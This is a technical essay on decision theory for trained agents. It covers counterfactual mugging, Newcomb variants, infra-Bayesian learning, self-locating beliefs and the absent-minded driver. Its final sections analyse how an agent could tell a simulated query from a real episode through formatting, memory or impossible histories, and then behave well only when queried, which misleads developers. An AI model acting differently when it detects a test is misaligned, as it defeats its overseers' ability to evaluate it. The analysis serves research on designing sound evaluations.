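To store these amounts, the theory replaces each probability distribution with a pair (λμ, *b*), called an *a-measure*. Here μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a scale factor, and *b* is an offset, a fixed amount of value that no later action can change. The pair gives a return function *f*, which assigns a payoff to each history, the value

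$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

When the agent makes an observation *L*, each pair changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big).$$

The product μ*L* keeps only the histories consistent with the observation. The factor (1 − *L*) picks out the histories that the observation ruled out, and *g* gives their payoffs, so the last term is their contribution to the expected reward. The update moves that contribution into the offset, whereas ordinary conditioning discards it. A final step rescales the whole set at once. The example below omits this step because it doesn't affect the order of the agent's options.

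In counterfactual mugging, the agent considers one environment in which Omega expects it to pay and another in which Omega expects it to refuse. Both start with λ = 1 and *b* = 0. When the coin lands heads, each environment keeps half of its probability. The offset *b* becomes ½ × 10,000 = 5,000 dollars in the environment where Omega expects payment and stays at zero in the other.

The agent also needs a rule for cases where it does something Omega didn't expect, since Omega is never wrong. Diffractor and Vanessa's rule is that an agent that contradicts the prediction goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward. An environment with an infinite reward can't be the worst one, so the agent in effect compares only cases in which Omega is right:

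| After heads | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½(−100) + 5,000 = 4,950 | ∞ | 4,950 |
| Refuse | ∞ | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |

The agent knows that the coin landed heads, and it pays. It still values paying at 4,950, as it did before the toss. Without the offset, paying would be worth −50 and refusing 0, so it would refuse. The agent updates on what it sees, but it reaches the ex ante optimal policy because the update preserves the value of the branch that didn't occur.

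Diffractor later reported that the infinite reward, which looks like a trick for getting the desired answer, follows from the mathematics once the theory is in its most elegant form. Newer versions don't use the infinite reward and instead give contradictory histories zero probability.

### Pseudocausality

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a more recent sequence of posts by Brittany Gelb, takes this newer approach using a model called a *supra-POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the current state. In a supra-POMDP, each action leads to a set of possible distributions over the next state, and the agent plans for the worst of them.

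To model a problem with a perfect predictor, Gelb makes each state a pair consisting of the policy that the predictor expects and the observations so far. Each episode can start with any expected policy, and the agent assigns no probabilities to these policies. If the agent acts as expected, the rules of the problem determine the next observation. If it does anything else, all the probability on that branch disappears. The agent tries to minimize its loss, a score from 0 to 1, and probability that has disappeared adds nothing to the loss. The worst case is therefore one where the predictor's expectation matches what the agent does, where possible.

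For counterfactual mugging, this model gives the right answer. Its worst-case losses for paying and refusing are the same as the true expected losses. It fails for transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. Let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. A policy now has to specify what the agent does with an empty box as well as a full one:

| If box B is empty | If box B is full | True loss | Worst-case loss in the model |
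|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0 | 1 |
| Take one | Take both | 1 | 1 |
| Take both | Take one | 0 | 0.999 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The problem's two optimal policies have a loss of 0, and both take only one box when it is full. In the model, the lowest worst-case loss is 0.999, and two policies achieve it. When the box is full, one of them takes only that box and the other takes both. An agent that relies on the model can therefore take both boxes without finding anything wrong with its choice.

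Suppose an agent would take both boxes if B were empty and only one if B were full, but the predictor wrongly expects it to take both in either case. The predictor therefore leaves B empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. The agent would have proved the predictor wrong if B had been full, but the prediction itself keeps B empty. Since nothing contradictory has happened, no probability disappears, and the model must include this outcome as a possibility with a loss of 0.999. A long run of full boxes wouldn't rule this out either, because each new episode again allows every prediction.

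Gelb's condition for avoiding this is *pseudocausality*. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy such that every suboptimal policy differs from it on some event that has positive probability under the suboptimal policy. Transparent Newcomb fails this condition. Always taking both boxes is suboptimal, but it differs from an optimal policy only when the box is full, and an agent that always takes both never sees a full box. The hitchhiker problem with a driver who predicts perfectly fails for the same reason, since a traveller who would refuse to pay never gets to town.

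Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because even an agent that refuses sees heads half the time. Informally, a problem is pseudocausal if an agent that the predictor has misjudged would have a real chance to prove the predictor wrong. The original Newcomb problem is also pseudocausal, because an agent facing a closed box can always do what the predictor didn't expect. So is a reversed version of transparent Newcomb, in which the predictor leaves box B empty only if the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy there is to take one box if B is empty and both if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing B empty does see it empty, so it actually makes that mistake.

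Gelb's sequence also has a theorem about repeated play of pseudocausal problems. As the agent gives more weight to later episodes, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss in the problem, and policies that are optimal in the model become optimal in the problem.

### How noise restores the optimum

Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability ε even for an agent that would take both. Every agent now has some chance of seeing a full box, and the problem becomes pseudocausal. The most an agent can win is now $1,001,000, so that counts as a loss of 0. Winning $1,000,000 is then a loss of about 0.001, and winning $1,000 is still a loss of about 0.999.

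In a single episode, noise isn't enough. An agent that would one-box on a full box still does worst when the predictor expects it to take both boxes. It then finds an empty box with probability 1 − ε, so its worst-case loss is about 0.999(1 − ε). Always taking both boxes has the same worst-case loss.

The difference appears over many episodes. Each time the predictor misjudges the one-boxing agent, the box is full anyway with probability ε. The agent then takes one box, which contradicts the prediction, so the whole history loses its probability and the losses from its earlier episodes no longer count. A history in which the predictor is wrong *n* times in a row keeps only (1 − ε)ⁿ of its probability. If ε is 1%, the one-boxing agent's worst-case average loss is about 0.37 over 100 episodes and 0.04 over 1,000, and it approaches 0.001 as the number of episodes grows. An agent that always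 takes both boxes stays at about 0.989, because the predictor is right about it and no probability disappears.

The same noise that left the earlier learner worse off lets the infra-Bayesian agent find the best policy. The earlier learner used each full box to compare two actions, and taking both boxes always earned $1,000 more. The infra-Bayesian agent treats a full box as evidence about what the predictor expects. A small ε helps only slowly, so in a short run, a nearly perfect predictor poses almost the same problem as a perfect one.

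### Should a learner be expected to succeed without noise?

Kosoy has argued, though she called the point debatable, that an agent shouldn't follow the ex ante optimal policy after it sees something its hypothesis rules out. She reasons that learning requires the agent to give up that hypothesis. An agent that expects box B always to be empty, and then finds it full, should turn to its other hypotheses. If it followed the ex ante optimal policy instead, it would be acting on assumptions it had just seen refuted, which Kosoy calls being "too updateless". She would make pseudocausality part of the definition of a fair decision problem, and would give up consistency with earlier plans in problems that lack it.

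A critic in the same discussion replied that learning agents should solve such problems despite the difficulty. He also thought the failure revealed something about the whole approach, because if the theory handles Newcomb's problem only when someone has excluded the contradictory cases by hand, it returns the answer its designer put in. Kosoy answered that ordinary reinforcement learners fail to converge to the best reward in many repeated games of this kind, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably converges to it in every pseudocausal one. But she described such a learner as a research goal, since nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with good guarantees for the kind of model that counterfactual mugging requires.

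Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem lay behind her view, but she didn't state one. Such a theorem would have to exclude some learners that do succeed. With a logged query, the slope for transparent Newcomb is positive at every *q*, even when the predictor is perfect. A learner that plays each policy for a while and compares the totals will also find that one-boxing pays about a million dollars more. Kosoy knew of methods that try out whole policies, but thought they missed the point because the agent is supposed to exploit regularities in the world. Her argument is more convincing for an agent that has to work out what to do from hypotheses about its surroundings, using only what it observes. Logging queries removes that restriction, since the training record of every episode then includes a full box.

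Kosoy later qualified her position to correct a mistake. She had been thinking partly of *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a version of the theory whose hypotheses describe the world from the outside, with the agent as one of the computations running in it. Such an agent would one-box in a simple repeated version of the noiseless problem, so pseudocausality isn't the right test for it. It still behaves differently from a fully updateless agent in more complicated cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent sees a light that could be green or red but is always red. It then presses one of two buttons and plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box after a green light. A fully updateless agent takes both boxes after red and would take only one after green. The physicalist agent might take both after either color, because if it remembered seeing green, it would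 conclude that its assumptions about the world needed revising.

### An implementation

The 2026 slot-machine paper describes what it calls the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. A set of a-measures is usually infinite, but only its corner points can determine the worst case, so the program stores those. The raw update maps straight lines to straight lines and never creates new corners, which keeps the calculation manageable.

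In the Newcomb experiment described earlier, the agent knew the rules from the start. It calculated the expected reward of each candidate policy and chose the best. It one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, as it should. There was no ambiguity for the worst-case rule to apply to, so an ordinary expected-value calculation over policies would have given the same answer.

Another experiment in the paper did involve learning. One of two slot machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and in "risky" worlds the player occasionally loses 1,000 on the better machine. The infra-Bayesian agent had no estimate of how likely a risky world was. When 99% of worlds were risky, it took that loss in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that wrongly believed only 1% were risky did so in 65% of runs, while one with the correct belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When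 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution reduced its reward. Its median regret (the reward it lost compared with the best policy) was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct belief.

The implementation handles only *stateless* problems, in which the agent chooses without first observing anything. This covers the original Newcomb problem, where the box is closed, but not counterfactual mugging, transparent Newcomb or the hitchhiker, where the agent decides after seeing heads, a full box or the town. The researchers call multi-step decisions the most important extension and report that some of this work has begun.

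## An agent that thinks it may be the simulated copy

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and is sure it is the real agent refuses to pay once it has seen heads, because paying can't change how the coin landed. But the query copy sees heads too, and a good copy can't tell that it is a copy. An agent that takes this into account may pay without being updateless. It updates on everything it sees and considers only what its action would cause, but it pays because it might be the copy, whose action determines Omega's payout.

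A self-locating belief is an agent's belief about which of several indistinguishable instances of itself it is. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask to what extent such beliefs can make a causal agent choose the ex ante optimal policy. They cite versions of the idea going back to 2005, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the statistician Radford Neal and others.

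### Asked for $100, or facing a full box, again

In counterfactual mugging, Omega runs the copy only on tails. Over many episodes, half of the instances that see "heads" are therefore real agents and half are copies, so the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is real, paying costs $100. If it is the copy, paying earns the real agent $10,000. Paying is therefore worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(10{,}000) = 4{,}950$$

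dollars, exactly the ex ante figure. The agent hasn't ignored its observation. As in the game with an extra time step, "heads" is simply no evidence about the coin.

If Omega also runs a copy when the coin lands heads, and that copy's answer has no effect, the agent could be in any of three equally frequent situations. Paying is then worth (10,000 − 100 + 0)/3 = 3,300 dollars on average, so the agent still pays.

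In transparent Newcomb, take an agent whose policy is to one-box on a full box and take the $1,000 if box B is empty. Every episode then contains one copy and one real agent looking at a full box. If the agent is the copy, taking both boxes leaves the real agent with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000, a loss of $999,000. If it is real, taking both gains $1,000. One-boxing is better by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(999{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000) = 499{,}000$$

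dollars. The hitchhiker problem gives the same number, because a traveller who seems to be in town may be the copy that the driver is using to decide whether to stop.

The probability that the agent is the copy depends on its own policy. If the predictor is perfect and the agent always takes both boxes, its real instance never sees a full box. An instance that sees one must therefore be the copy, and one-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 more, so the agent has a reason to abandon its policy. In general, the advantage of one-boxing equals the gap that a Q-learner estimates when its replay buffer includes logged queries, because the buffer averages over the same instances that this agent thinks it might be.

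### What the copy has to want

This reasoning counts $10,000 as a gain for the copy, although the copy will never receive it. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* explicitly assumes that an agent that knew it was a simulation would act to benefit its real counterpart. The post concedes that the theory may fail at this assumption. If the copy cared only about what happened to itself, the agent would see a one-half chance of losing $100 and no possible gain, so it would refuse to pay.

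The question doesn't arise in Cooper and colleagues' framework because they define utility by how the whole episode ends, which gives every instance of the agent the same goal. Their theorems assume this shared goal and don't show why a copy would have to care about the real agent.

Whether a trained agent and its simulated copy share goals depends on what the agent has come to value. An agent that wants a certain account to contain more money wants the same thing whether or not it is a copy, but an agent that wants to receive money itself may not. When a program logs the query, it credits the copy's answer with the real agent's reward. This reinforces the answer that a copy with shared goals would give, though an agent could learn to give that answer without having those goals.

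The copy acts first, Omega predicts second and the real agent acts last, so no choice affects an earlier prediction. Someone commenting on the post had objected that a decision theory in which this happens is no longer CDT. As Cooper and colleagues point out, each instance influences either the prediction or the real choice, whereas in functional decision theory a single decision influences both. Causal reasoning can handle the agent's uncertainty about which instance it is, which another comment compared to knowing that you are descended from a famous person but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

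### The absent-minded driver

The fractions so far came from counting instances, and not everyone accepts that method. The standard test case is from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver sits in a bar planning his trip home. Taking the second exit from the highway gets him home, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two intersections look the same, and at the second he won't remember having passed the first. He therefore needs one rule for both. If he continues with probability *c* at each intersection, his expected payoff is

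$$J = 4c(1-c) + c^2 = 4c - 3c^2,$$

which is highest at *c* = ⅔, where it equals 4/3.

Suppose first that he can't randomize. His best plan is never to exit, which earns 1. When he reaches an intersection, he is equally likely to be at either one, because his plan takes him through both. Exiting therefore seems to be worth ½(0) + ½(4) = 2. He now wants to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would reach an intersection.

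Randomizing doesn't remove the problem by itself. Whether the driver wants to depart from *c* = ⅔ depends on where he thinks he is, and there are two standard answers:

- *Thirding* weights each intersection by how often he visits it. He always reaches the first and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5.
- *Halfing* gives each possible trip its ordinary probability and divides that equally among the intersections on the trip. The trip that ends at the first exit has probability ⅓. The other trips have probability ⅔ in total, half of which goes to each intersection. The first intersection gets ⅔ and the second gets ⅓.

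The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. On waking, a thirder gives heads a probability of ⅓ and a halfer gives it ½. Thirding is also known as the self-indication assumption (SIA), and halfing as the self-sampling assumption (SSA). (There are several versions of SSA. The one used here counts only instances that have the same observation.)

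His answer also depends on what he thinks his choice affects. A causal driver assumes he is choosing only at this intersection and will follow the original plan at the other. An evidential driver assumes he will do the same thing at both. The table shows the probability of continuing that each kind of driver can settle on, and the expected payoff judged from the bar.

| Beliefs | Causal driver | Evidential driver |
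|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 0.67 (payoff 1.33) | 0.44 (payoff 1.19) |
| Halfing | 0.74 (payoff 1.32) | 0.67 (payoff 1.33) |

Two of the four combinations reach the optimum. For the causal thirder at *c* = ⅔, exiting is worth ⅖ × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth ⅓(4) + ⅔(1) = 2 from the first intersection and 1 from the second. Its overall value is therefore ⅗(2) + ⅖(1) = 8/5, the same as exiting, so the driver has no reason to change his plan.

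Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on which beliefs are correct, but they showed that halfers can lose money. In a case with the structure of Sleeping Beauty, a halfer accepts a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin produced one waking and loses $1 if it produced two. Someone offers the bet at every waking, so the halfer wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows more generally that in games where the payoffs from separate wakings add up, a causal thirder always maximizes the ex ante payoff. A causal halfer sometimes doesn't, because halfing puts too little weight on outcomes with many wakings.

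An agent that thinks it may be the simulated copy can still choose the worse policy, depending on the probability it gives to being the copy. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor for the original Newcomb problem that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the closed box, and on tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. A thirder gives a probability of ⅓ to being the simulation, and a halfer gives ¼. If the closed box can hold $1,000,000, both take one box. If it can hold only $2,500, one-boxing is still the better policy, because it adds $1,250 to the box's expected contents and gives up $1,000. The thirder expects to gain ⅓ × $2,500 = $833 from one-boxing and lose ⅔ × $1,000 = $667, so it takes one box. The halfer expects to gain $625 and lose $750, so it takes both.

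### Taylor's theorem

In a memoryless environment, the agent's action depends only on its current observation, and several states may produce the same observation. Jessica Taylor proved in 2016 that in such an environment, every updateless policy is also a causal decision theory (CDT) policy under the self-indication assumption (SIA). Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved much the same result for decision trees. Counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb are both memoryless environments if Omega predicts by running the agent.

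A policy π is a CDT policy under SIA if, after each observation *o*, it only takes actions *a* that maximize

$$\sum_{s} P_{\text{SIA}}(s \mid o)\; Q_\pi(s, a).$$

The sum covers the states *s* that produce *o*. *Q* is the expected payoff of taking *a* in *s* this once and following π everywhere else. The SIA probability of a state is the expected number of visits to it, *N*(*s*), divided by the expected number of visits to all states that produce *o*.

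To see why an optimal policy must meet this condition, move a small probability ε from action *a* to action *b* after observation *o*. Each visit to a state that produces *o* then gains ε times the difference between the two actions' values, so the expected payoff of the whole policy changes by

$$\Delta J = \varepsilon \sum_s N(s)\,\big[Q_\pi(s,b) - Q_\pi(s,a)\big] + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2.$$

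The leftover terms come from episodes in which the change alters two or more actions, and they become negligible as ε shrinks. The weights in the main sum are proportional to the SIA probabilities, so the sum is positive exactly when a CDT agent with SIA beliefs would prefer *b* to *a*. An optimal policy therefore gives such an agent no reason to deviate, because otherwise a small change to the policy would raise its ex ante payoff.

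This result is discouraging for someone trying to interpret a trained agent. As long as the environment makes its predictions by running the agent on the same observation the real agent would get, a causal agent with SIA beliefs could do whatever an updateless agent does.

### Stable policies that are far from optimal

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. Suppose the driver's payoffs are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both. He should never exit. But if his policy is always to exit, he knows that any intersection he reaches is the first. If he continued, he would exit at the second under that policy and get 0. Exiting now gets him 1, so he exits. Both policies are therefore stable for a causal driver with SIA beliefs, although never exiting earns twice as much.

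A gradient learner can get stuck in the same place. The expected payoff is

$$J = 1 - c + 2c^2,$$

which has a slope of 4*c* − 1. A learner that starts with a probability of continuing below ¼ learns always to exit, and one that starts above ¼ learns always to continue. An updateless agent compares whole policies and picks the one that earns 2.

Even the worst possible policy can pass the test. Cooper and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between twins in which one twin decides twice, with no memory of the first decision. Three policies are stable for the other twin. Cooperating about 88% of the time is the best policy there is, never cooperating is slightly worse, and cooperating about 36% of the time is the worst policy available. (At 36% the slope is zero, so a causal agent is indifferent, but a gradient learner would move away from it after the slightest nudge.)

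An evidential agent with halfing beliefs would escape the driver's trap, because it assumes that continuing at one intersection means continuing at both. It can still settle on a worse policy when the decisions follow different observations. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and chooses again. Going right both times is best, but going left both times is also stable, because changing either choice alone lowers the payoff.

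The three problems about Omega, the boxes and the driver with the lie detector have no such trap. The slope of their ex ante payoff is always positive, so the updateless response to the costly observation is the only stable one in each problem.

### How hard the optimum is to find

In larger problems, an updateless agent faces a much harder computation than a causal agent does. Computer scientists study this using games in which a single player forgets things. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that finding the best strategy in these games is NP-hard, even with a single observation. This means that no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists think none exists. Determining whether any stable strategy reaches a given payoff is also NP-hard, so an agent can't avoid the difficulty by considering only stable strategies.

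Finding a stable strategy is easier than finding an optimal one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a computer can find a stable strategy in polynomial time if moderate precision is enough. Approximating the optimal payoff is NP-hard for any fixed permitted error below one eighth of the payoff range.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde and colleagues compared solution methods on 61 problems, including simulated safety tests of AI agents. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees a global optimum when it finishes, finished only on tiny problems. Gradient descent, which looks only for a stable strategy, could handle much larger ones. *Regret matching*, a family of methods used in poker programs, usually reached a stable strategy faster than gradient descent, often by orders of magnitude. Its payoffs were at least as high, and often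 higher.

These results concern the hardest cases, so they don't imply that counterfactual mugging is difficult, but they do affect how to interpret a failure. If an agent trained on a large problem settles on a stable but inferior policy, it may be reasoning causally about which instance it is. But gradient descent on the ex ante payoff often reaches such a policy too, so the failure is weak evidence for either explanation.

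### When the predictor is not simply a copy

Taylor's theorem requires every prediction to come from an instance of the agent. Cooper and colleagues relax this by letting other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, depend on the agent's policy through almost any function. They then look for self-locating beliefs that make the ex ante optimal policy stable for a causal agent.

The easiest case is a predictor that behaves as if it ran the agent several times and applied a rule to the sampled actions. This is possible exactly when the function can be written as a polynomial with no negative coefficients. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the forgetful twin acts as if she simulated her sister three times before each decision and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Her two decisions therefore involve six simulations, so the sister assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation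 and 1/7 to being the real sister. With these beliefs, cooperating 88% of the time is stable.

If the function is only continuous, the agent can approximate it by imagining more and more simulations. If it is differentiable (smooth enough to have a slope everywhere), the agent needs no simulations. It can instead use a method Cooper and colleagues call *generalized generalized thirding*, which weights each part of the world by how strongly that part responds to small changes in the agent's policy. They prove that a policy is then stable exactly when the slope of the ex ante payoff is zero or negative in every direction the agent could shift its policy. The optimal policy always meets this condition, but worse policies can too.

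If the function has jumps, no reasonable set of beliefs always works. Suppose the predictor in transparent Newcomb fills box B whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least one half. The best policy is to one-box exactly half the time, which always gets the million and averages another $500 from the small box. A causal agent will randomize only if it is indifferent between the two actions, which requires a particular balance between the chance of being real and the chance of influencing the prediction. If the small box holds $2,000 instead of $1,000, the best policy stays the same but the balance has to change, even though an agent's beliefs about whether it is real or simulated shouldn't depend on how much money is in a box.

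Cooper and colleagues prove a stronger theorem. They give a single problem whose only optimal policy is unstable under every theory of self-locating belief that assigns some probability to being each exact copy that might exist and none to situations that can't occur.

An agent can also choose badly when it shares randomness with its simulated copy. In another of their examples, the predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in one of two boxes, choosing a box that the copy didn't take. The real agent may then pay $1 to take one of the boxes. If the copy and the real agent randomize independently, choosing a box at random earns 50 cents on average. If they always make the same random choices, as in the semi-deterministic environments described earlier, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But if the copy takes neither, the predictor puts the $3 in a random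 box, and the real agent would gain on average by taking one. An agent that gives any probability to being real will therefore want to take a box.

### Where the two explanations part

An updateless agent pays because paying is part of the best policy, while a causal agent with self-locating beliefs pays because it may be a simulated copy. The causal agent's reason disappears if Omega predicts without running a copy, for example by proving from the agent's source code that it would pay, or by using a separate model fitted to records of its past behaviour. No instance of the agent then sees "heads" when the coin lands tails, so an agent that sees "heads" knows it is real. The causal agent therefore refuses, while the updateless agent still pays.

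*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that such cases are rare, because a reliable predictor almost has to be a simulator. If the predictor failed to model some process inside the agent, the agent could use that process to make unpredictable choices. The argument is plausible for an agent trying to be unpredictable, but many agents aren't. A predictor can tell that a traveller who always keeps promises will keep this one without simulating the traveller's thoughts.

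In another reply, Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nothing simulates the agent. If behavior is what makes something an instance of the agent, then anything certain to match the agent's choice might count as one. A causal agent that accepts this will pay in most of the same cases as an updateless one. But it then holds the very strange belief that it might be a line in a proof. It is also hard to say what this agent believes that an updateless agent doesn't.

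There is also no sharp line between reading an agent's policy and running the agent. If the agent is a small network that turns an observation directly into a probability of paying, an environment that feeds in "heads" to read that probability performs the same calculation as the agent does when it decides, so it is running a copy of the agent. With a language model that reasons before answering, a predictor might instead estimate the answer from the model's internal state before the model has written any reasoning.

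The explanations can also part when the agent knows it is real, but only if the predictor responds to what the agent would do *with that knowledge*. Suppose the real agent's request for $100 carries a mark that says "this is not a simulation". The outcome depends on what Omega predicts and how:

| How Omega predicts | Causal agent, on seeing the mark | Updateless agent, on seeing the mark |
|---|---|---|
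| Runs a copy on the request without the mark | Refuses | Refuses |
| Runs a copy on the request with the mark, and the agent doubts the mark | Pays | Pays |
| Runs a copy on the request with the mark, and the agent trusts the mark | Refuses | Pays |
| Works out the response to the marked request without running the agent | Refuses | Pays |

In the first row, Omega never checks how the agent responds to a marked request, so even an updateless agent has no reason to pay when it sees the mark. Its best policy is to pay only when the mark is missing, which earns $5,000 on average instead of $4,950. An experimenter who tells the real agent that it is real, but leaves this out of the query, would see both kinds of agent refuse and could wrongly conclude that neither is updateless.

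In the third row, the causal agent is mistaken about the facts, because its copy also sees the mark, and for the copy the mark is false. An agent that knew how Omega works would doubt the mark and so belong in the second row. The last row is the only one where the agent can understand the situation perfectly, know that it is real, and still face a prediction about exactly this choice. There the causal agent keeps its $100, and only the updateless agent pays.

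## Shortcuts that earn the reward, and problems that expose them

An updateless agent has a reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, and so does a causal agent that thinks it may be the copy. But training reinforces whatever raises the reward, regardless of the agent's reasons. An agent that can tell the query from the real request, and pays only in the query, earns more than either of them.

### Paying only in the query

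Let *c* be the probability that the copy pays and *q* the probability that the real agent pays. The expected reward is

$$J = 5{,}000\,c - 50\,q.$$

If the agent can't tell the query from the real request, *c* and *q* are equal, and it can earn at most $4,950 per episode, which it does by always paying. If it can tell them apart, it can set *c* to 1 and *q* to 0 and earn $5,000. The same trick is worth $1,000 in each of the other two problems. An agent facing the transparent boxes can leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and the traveller can get the ride without paying.

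In an environment with such a cue, paying only in the query is the ex ante optimal policy, and an updateless agent that knew about the cue would adopt it too. The mistake is therefore in the environment, which differs slightly from the counterfactual mugging the developer meant to build, rather than in the learning algorithm.

An unreliable cue is harder to exploit. Refusing a real request saves $100, while refusing in a query forfeits $10,000, so refusing is worthwhile only if the cue makes the agent more than 100 times as likely to be real as to be the copy. In transparent Newcomb and the hitchhiker problem, the ratio has to be about 1,000. But an unreliable cue can still sometimes prove that a request is real. If a certain line of text appears in every query and in half of the real requests, any request without the line must be real. The agent can refuse those requests, pay the others,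 and earn $4,975.

A cue can take a long time to affect what the agent does in reality. Suppose the program logs the query, and the agent's tendency to pay depends on two weights that both start at zero. The first always applies, and the second applies only in queries, where the cue is present. (The S-shaped function from before turns the total into a probability.) At first both weights rise, because the +5,000 from queries far outweighs the −50 from real requests, and the agent comes to pay in about 98% of its real episodes. By then it pays almost every time in the query, so the queries barely change the weights, and the −50 has the larger effect. The rate of real payment then falls, taking about three times as many steps to return to 50% as it took to reach its peak, and it keeps falling after that. A developer who stopped training at the peak would see an agent that pays when it really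 sees heads.

### Where the cues come from

The most obvious way for an agent to tell the real request from the query is to remember the query and recognise the real request as the second one. In the hitchhiker problem, the query always comes first, so the agent only needs to count how often it has been in town this episode. Missing memory can also reveal the query. If the environment starts the copy without the agent's file of notes, the copy can recognise the query from the empty file.

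Formatting is a less obvious way for an agent to tell the query from the real episode. Programmers often write the code that builds the query separately from the code that runs the real episode, so the two messages may differ by a blank line, a time stamp or a missing tool. An agent with access to a bank account can also check whether the $100 is there. These differences don't affect a small network that receives only the word "heads", but a language model receives all of them as input.

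A third source is an impossible history, one that includes an action the agent would never have taken. This could easily happen with a language model, because a developer who wants to query it mid-conversation may write its earlier replies for it.

### Reality Check

Alexander and colleagues built an agent that uses this third cue deliberately. Their Reality Check transformation takes any agent π and returns a modified agent:

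$$\pi_{\text{RC}}(h) = \begin{cases} \pi(h) & \text{if } h \text{ is possible for } \pi_{\text{RC}}, \\ \pi(x_1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here *h* is a history and *x*₁ is its first percept. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in *h*. If so, it acts as π would. If not, it freezes and repeats its first action from then on. Alexander and colleagues prove that an agent and its Reality Check are traditionally equivalent, so they behave the same way in every ordinary environment. Even in an extended environment, the two choose the same action after any history that the modified agent actually experiences, and only the copies freeze.

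In Ignore Rewards, the agent has to match a copy that trains on the same actions with every reward set to zero. An ordinary learner's actions depend on its rewards, so the agent eventually does something the copy would not have done. The copy then has a history it could not have produced, and it freezes. From then on, the environment rewards one fixed action and penalizes all others, which almost any learner can handle.

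Alexander and colleagues tested this by combining Ignore Rewards with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They compare the result to a video game with several joysticks that differ only in colour. Every joystick controls the cart equally well, but the player loses points for using a different one from the copy. In CartPole, each step earns 1 if the agent's choice matches the copy's and −1 if it doesn't. A second version rewarded the agent for choosing as it would have with half its learning rate. They ran DQN and PPO with and without the Reality Check for 10,000 episodes each, using ten random seeds. Both learners earned significantly more with the Reality Check in both versions.

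Alexander and colleagues interpret this as self-reflection. An agent has to put itself in its earlier self's place to judge whether it would really have taken the actions in its history. They compare the agent to someone who suspects they are dreaming and wonders how they got there. They suggest that agents modified this way would tend to score higher on their general measure of self-reflection, but concede that this depends on how the measure weights different environments.

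But their own explanation of the higher scores also supports the reading that the real agent learns a constant instead of learning to predict itself. They write that the frozen copy repeats one action, and that this "trivializes" the environment's dependence on what the agent would do. The copy's answers are constant because a programmer added a rule that makes them so.

Tempting Button helps decide between these readings. It changes only the latest observation, so the agent really took all the earlier actions in the copy's history. The history is therefore possible, the Reality Check never triggers, and the modified agent pushes the button exactly as often as the original. The transformation helps only when the query contains an impossible history. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that an environment could punish freezing, though they consider such environments contrived.

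Another variant takes a chosen default action instead of repeating the first action. If Omega's query came with an impossible history and the default was "pay", an agent that refuses all real requests would pay in every query and earn the full $5,000 without learning anything.

### Coins that the agent can calculate

In some versions of counterfactual mugging, a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss. Omega might ask for $100 if the billionth digit of π is even. If the digit is odd, Omega would award the $10,000 only if the agent would have paid when told it was even. Someone who can't calculate the digit is as uncertain about whether it is even as about how a coin will land.

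To train an agent on this game, a developer would use a different digit in each episode. When the digit is odd, the environment has to show the copy a false statement, namely that the digit is even. An agent that can calculate digits of π will recognise the statement as false and know that it is the copy. It will pay when the statement is false and refuse when it is true. Suppose the agent's calculation is right with probability *a*. Paying only when the statement seems false then earns

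$$5{,}000\,a - 50\,(1-a)$$

dollars, which is more than 4,950 when *a* is above about 0.990. An agent that is right 98% of the time should therefore always pay, and one that is right 99.5% of the time should trust its arithmetic. Giving a trained agent a calculator could turn the first into the second, if the agent has learned to respond to the odds and not merely to pay.

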